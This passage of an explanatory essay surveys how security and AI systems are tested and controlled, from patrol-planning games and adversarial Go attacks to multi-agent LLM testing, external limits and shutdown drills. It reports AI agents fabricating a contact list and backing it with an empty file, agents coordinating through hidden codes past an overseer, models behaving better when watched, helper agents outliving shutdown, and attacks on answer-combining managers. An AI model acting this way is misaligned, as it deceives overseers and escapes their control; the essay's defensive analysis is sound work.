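If the guard protects A a fraction p of the time and B the rest, an informed attacker causes an expected loss of 4(1 − p) at A or bp at B, whichever is larger, where 4 is A's worth and b is B's true worth. The cautious plan is to assume the worst value, b = 4, and split protection evenly, which guarantees an expected loss of at most 2. But if B is worth only 2, the attacker goes to A and still causes an expected loss of 2, whereas protecting A two-thirds of the time would have reduced it to 4/3.

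Another method is to minimize the largest possible *regret*, the extra loss compared with the best plan for B's true worth. With p between 1/2 and 2/3, the regret is 4(1 − p) − 4/3 if B is worth 2, and 4p − 2 if B is worth 4. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at p = 7/12.

| Share of time at A | Loss if B is worth 2 | Loss if B is worth 4 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (the guard's first plan) | 4/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
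| 7/12 (smallest regret) | 5/3 | 7/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (smallest worst loss) | 2 | 2 | 2/3 |

The guard could also assign probabilities to the possible values of B. If B is worth either 2 or 4, the first plan has the lowest average loss when 2 is more likely, and the even split does when 4 is more likely. A small change in the probabilities near 50% therefore switches the plan from one extreme to the other, so this method works well only if the probabilities have some basis.

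None of these plans protects against a value outside the range. If B is really worth 8, the even split loses 4, when a loss of 8/3 was achievable. The guard could plan for values up to 8, which guarantees a loss of at most 8/3, but would then lose twice as much as necessary if B is worth 2. No plan protects a site that is missing from the list.

### Patrols at Los Angeles airport and in Boston harbour

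Police at Los Angeles airport introduced ARMOR, a program for planning patrols, in 2007. It allows for several types of attacker, each with different values and a probability of being the type the police face. Schroeder de Witt lists it among the foundational work on security games.

The US Coast Guard began using a similar program, PROTECT, for its patrol boats in Boston in 2011. Eric Shieh, Bo An and colleagues described it in *PROTECT* (2012). Like Rahman and colleagues' model, PROTECT assumes that attackers make mistakes. The developers found in simulations that it handled uncertainty better than a program that assumed a perfect attacker.

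ARMOR's developers compared its plans with uniformly random ones by calculating the expected losses under each. This calculation can help check the program's mathematics, but it cannot reveal errors in the table of values. In the two-site example, the guard's false table gives an expected loss of 4/3 for the mistaken split and 2 for the correct one, so the mistaken split would have scored better on this test.

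In the Boston evaluation, the developers compared real patrols from before and after the program's introduction. A team of mock attackers studied both sets of patrols and judged that the new ones deterred attacks better. This evaluation is more informative because the mock attackers could use knowledge that was not in the program's table, although they were still guessing at what a terrorist would notice.

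Real attacks are too rare to show whether a security system works. If a port faces a 1% chance of attack each year and better patrols halve it, the chance of ten years without an attack rises only from about 90% to 95%. Ten such years are therefore almost no evidence that the patrols work.

These programs do not need to act within seconds, so speed is not a problem. Their main drawbacks are that experts must spend time estimating what each target is worth and that officers cannot predict their duty rosters far ahead.

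### Attackers trained against the finished system

A program can try millions of attacks on a system, far more than the few that human mock attackers can try. The best-known example comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program that plays better than any human, learned mostly by playing against itself. Its goal was simply to win, so little was wrong with its specification.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker by rewarding it for beating a fixed copy of KataGo, which could not learn from the games. The attacker won more than 97% of them, though it did not play Go well. It let KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the research team, learned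 the trick and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo trained against copies of itself, which rarely played this way, so it was unprepared for an opponent who did. The network defenders in the CAGE simulations had the same problem.

Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). These were a version of KataGo trained on positions that contained the trick, a version trained over nine rounds against new attackers, and a new program with a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but freshly trained attackers still won 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring-shaped attack. A defence that stops an earlier attacker may therefore have learned to recognise the attack without losing the weakness, so testers need to train a new attacker after every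 repair.

Researchers now use the same approach on groups of language models. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) studies systems in which a manager gives one task to several agents and combines their answers. An attacker who controls some of the agents drafts false answers, tries them on its own copy of the manager, gets a critique of why they failed, and revises them. The attacker succeeded in up to 100% of cases against existing ways of combining answers.

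The researchers also built a defence that picks the answer closest in meaning to a large enough share of the others. It withstood even attacks tailored to it, a stricter test than most defences undergo. However, it depends on most agents being honest, and it can select an answer that agents agree on even if it is false. In the Hugging Face attack, nearly all of OpenAI's agents believed in a check on their work that did not exist, so a rule that favoured the most typical answer would have favoured that false belief.

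A successful attack proves that the system has a weakness, but a failed one doesn't prove that it has none, because the attacker may have been too weak or stopped too soon. The method also requires many attempts against the system, which is easy for a board game but impossible for a working power grid. Testers of systems like the grid have to attack a simulator, and may find errors in the simulator rather than weaknesses in the system. Fixing weaknesses can also reduce performance, as it did for the CAGE defenders trained against several attackers.

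### Tests of whole populations of agents

Testing one system against a trained attacker does not show how a thousand copies of that system would behave together. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends testing the complete group in the arrangement it will have in use. Testers start with a few agents and a narrow choice of actions in a closed environment, and add more as they gain confidence. They also introduce faults on purpose, for example by disabling one agent, corrupting a message or supplying contradictory data, and see whether the group contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

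Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and the group searched for it for four days while people kept telling them it did not exist. Testing o3 alone might have caught the invention, but only a group test could show how an empty file convinced the other agents.

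Using models from different companies did not prevent this. Reid and colleagues also cite a comparison of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong options, two models that chose among them at random would agree a third of the time. Ten different models may therefore provide much less protection than ten models whose errors are independent.

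Monitoring the agents' messages may not be enough to detect a problem. In an example from Schroeder de Witt, two malicious agents coordinate through hidden codes on a public message board while an overseer sees only harmless posts. Testers therefore need to measure what the group does as well as what it writes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face made little effort to hide from people, so monitoring their messages would have worked, but later groups may be more careful.

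Population tests are poor at ruling out rare failures. To be 95% confident that a group fails in fewer than 1% of runs, testers need 299 runs in a row without a failure. If each run has 1,200 agents, testers must run almost 360,000 agents in total, and some of OpenAI's agents worked for days. Reid and colleagues note that the same starting point can lead to different results, and that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents.

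A company cannot put its rivals' agents into its own simulation. It can build substitutes, but these probably share its assumptions about how agents behave. A simulated stock market in 2009 might well have included high-frequency traders without reproducing the "hot potato" trading of 2010. Reid and colleagues propose that organisations whose agents will meet should agree to test them together in a shared environment, like the neutral test sites that SIPRI suggested. These tests would still leave out the agents of strangers on the open internet. The results can also go out of date, because agents adapt to each other and companies replace their models.

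For these reasons, failing a population test is strong evidence that a system is dangerous, but passing one is weaker evidence that it is safe. Some models also behave better when a situation looks like a test. The tests carry a risk too, since the attack on Hugging Face began in one.

Apart from computing costs, population tests delay a system's release but don't slow the system in use. Changes made in response to the tests may delay release further and also slow the system in use. In a research agenda, Schroeder de Witt treats the trade-off between security and performance as a central question, and considers it unanswered for agents that communicate freely in ordinary language.

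### Limits enforced outside the agent

Tests will miss some errors, so designers also build limits that work even when the agent is wrong. Examples include circuit breakers in markets, ride-through rules on power grids, and limits built into a single machine, such as a fighter aircraft.

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System in 2014. The system continually predicts the aircraft's path, compares it with a stored terrain map and calculates the last moment at which a sharp recovery would still clear the ground. If the pilot has not pulled up by then, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up with about five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot. It does this without determining why the aircraft is diving, so it can respond whether the pilot has fainted, become disoriented or concentrated too long on a target.

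The system has saved more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student fainted during a hard turn, and the aircraft recovered by itself. These rescues are much better evidence that the system works than several years without an incident, because each aircraft was seconds from hitting the ground with nobody in effective control.

The designers considered it more important to leave the pilot alone than to prevent every crash. An earlier recovery would save a few more aircraft, but it would interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose, and they might then switch the system off. Because the system waits until almost the last moment, it has very little effect on performance in normal flight.

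The hazard is unusually simple, though, because the ground is fixed and mapped and, unlike an adversary, cannot exploit weaknesses in the software. The system has no information about other aircraft, so it cannot check whether its climb will lead into one. Senczyszyn and colleagues note that protective software of this kind works well against known hazards but poorly against behaviour its designers did not anticipate.

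OpenAI's sandboxes also limited the agent from outside, but they failed because they shared a server. A safeguard can also be given the wrong goal, as happened with the dip counters in Virginia and the trading firms' automatic pauses in 2010.

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to identify the hazards and then controlling where information can go. Normally, whatever a tool returns is added to the model's input and can influence everything the model does afterwards. Under the proposal, software outside the model would track information and block forbidden uses. For example, a hospital could prevent anything in a patient's record from reaching an outgoing email, regardless of the model's output. Changing a model's instructions can make a bad action less likely but cannot block it in this way.

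A simpler limit is to require agents to pass work to each other on a fixed form. Reid and colleagues imagine an assistant that asks a booking agent in ordinary prose for a flight to Sydney but omits the departure airport. The booking agent guesses and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the empty field would stop the booking until someone filled it in. However, a form cannot catch a wrong airport, and it gives agents no way to mention anything its designers did not foresee.

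All such limits reduce what an agent can do. Reid and colleagues found that the companies they consulted kept customer-facing agents to narrow tasks, which made the agents easier to control but worse at solving unusual problems. Leveson would exclude AI from nuclear command systems altogether, even if that meant losing some useful functions. That seems reasonable where one error could start a war, but few companies would accept the same loss in a booking system.

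### Drills for stopping a group

If the limits fail, people need to be able to stop the agents. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a *stand-down drill*, in which the organisation orders its agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and are no longer doing anything. An agent's own report that it has stopped is not enough, because its tools may still work. The article argues that agents should pass the drill before they get access to any systems, and that the drill must take place while they are working as a team.

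Teams of agents are harder to stop than single agents because agents can start other agents. Reid and colleagues describe people shutting down a supervising agent while the helpers it created keep running unseen. They recommend that each agent automatically pass a shutdown order to its helpers, and that the platform cap the number of agents and the resources they use. They also recommend a time limit for every agent, which works even if the shutdown order gets lost.

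In a large group, each agent must shut down extremely reliably. If each of 1,200 agents stops 99% of the time, about 12 will keep running. For a 95% chance that all of them stop, each one must stop 99.996% of the time, assuming failures are independent. Cutting off access at a point that every agent has to use, such as the server that holds their passwords, is therefore better than relying on each agent to obey.

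A drill should also interrupt agents in the middle of their work, because many orders to busy defenders in the CAGE 4 simulator disappeared without an error message. The OpenAI case suggests that the drill should also include cancelling keys and deleting shared files. Agents in a later test there used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping the agents alone would not have been enough.

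A successful drill shows that the switch works, but not that anyone will use it in time. OpenAI's staff could have stopped their agents on 27 June but decided they did not need to. Reid and colleagues suggest also testing the supervisors, by slipping known errors into the work they normally check and counting how many they catch. Even a well-drilled organisation can stop only its own agents, so a drill offers little protection against an attacker or a rival's trading program.

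Drills in stopping a system interrupt useful work, and a real stop can be dangerous. When the Air Force stopped Patriot crews from firing without its approval in 2003, it protected friendly aircraft but left troops more exposed to missiles. A program that halts halfway through switching a power line may leave the grid worse off than before. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what a system should do when it is told to stop. A trading program can cancel its orders and wait, but a program flying an F-16 in a dive has to climb before it stops.
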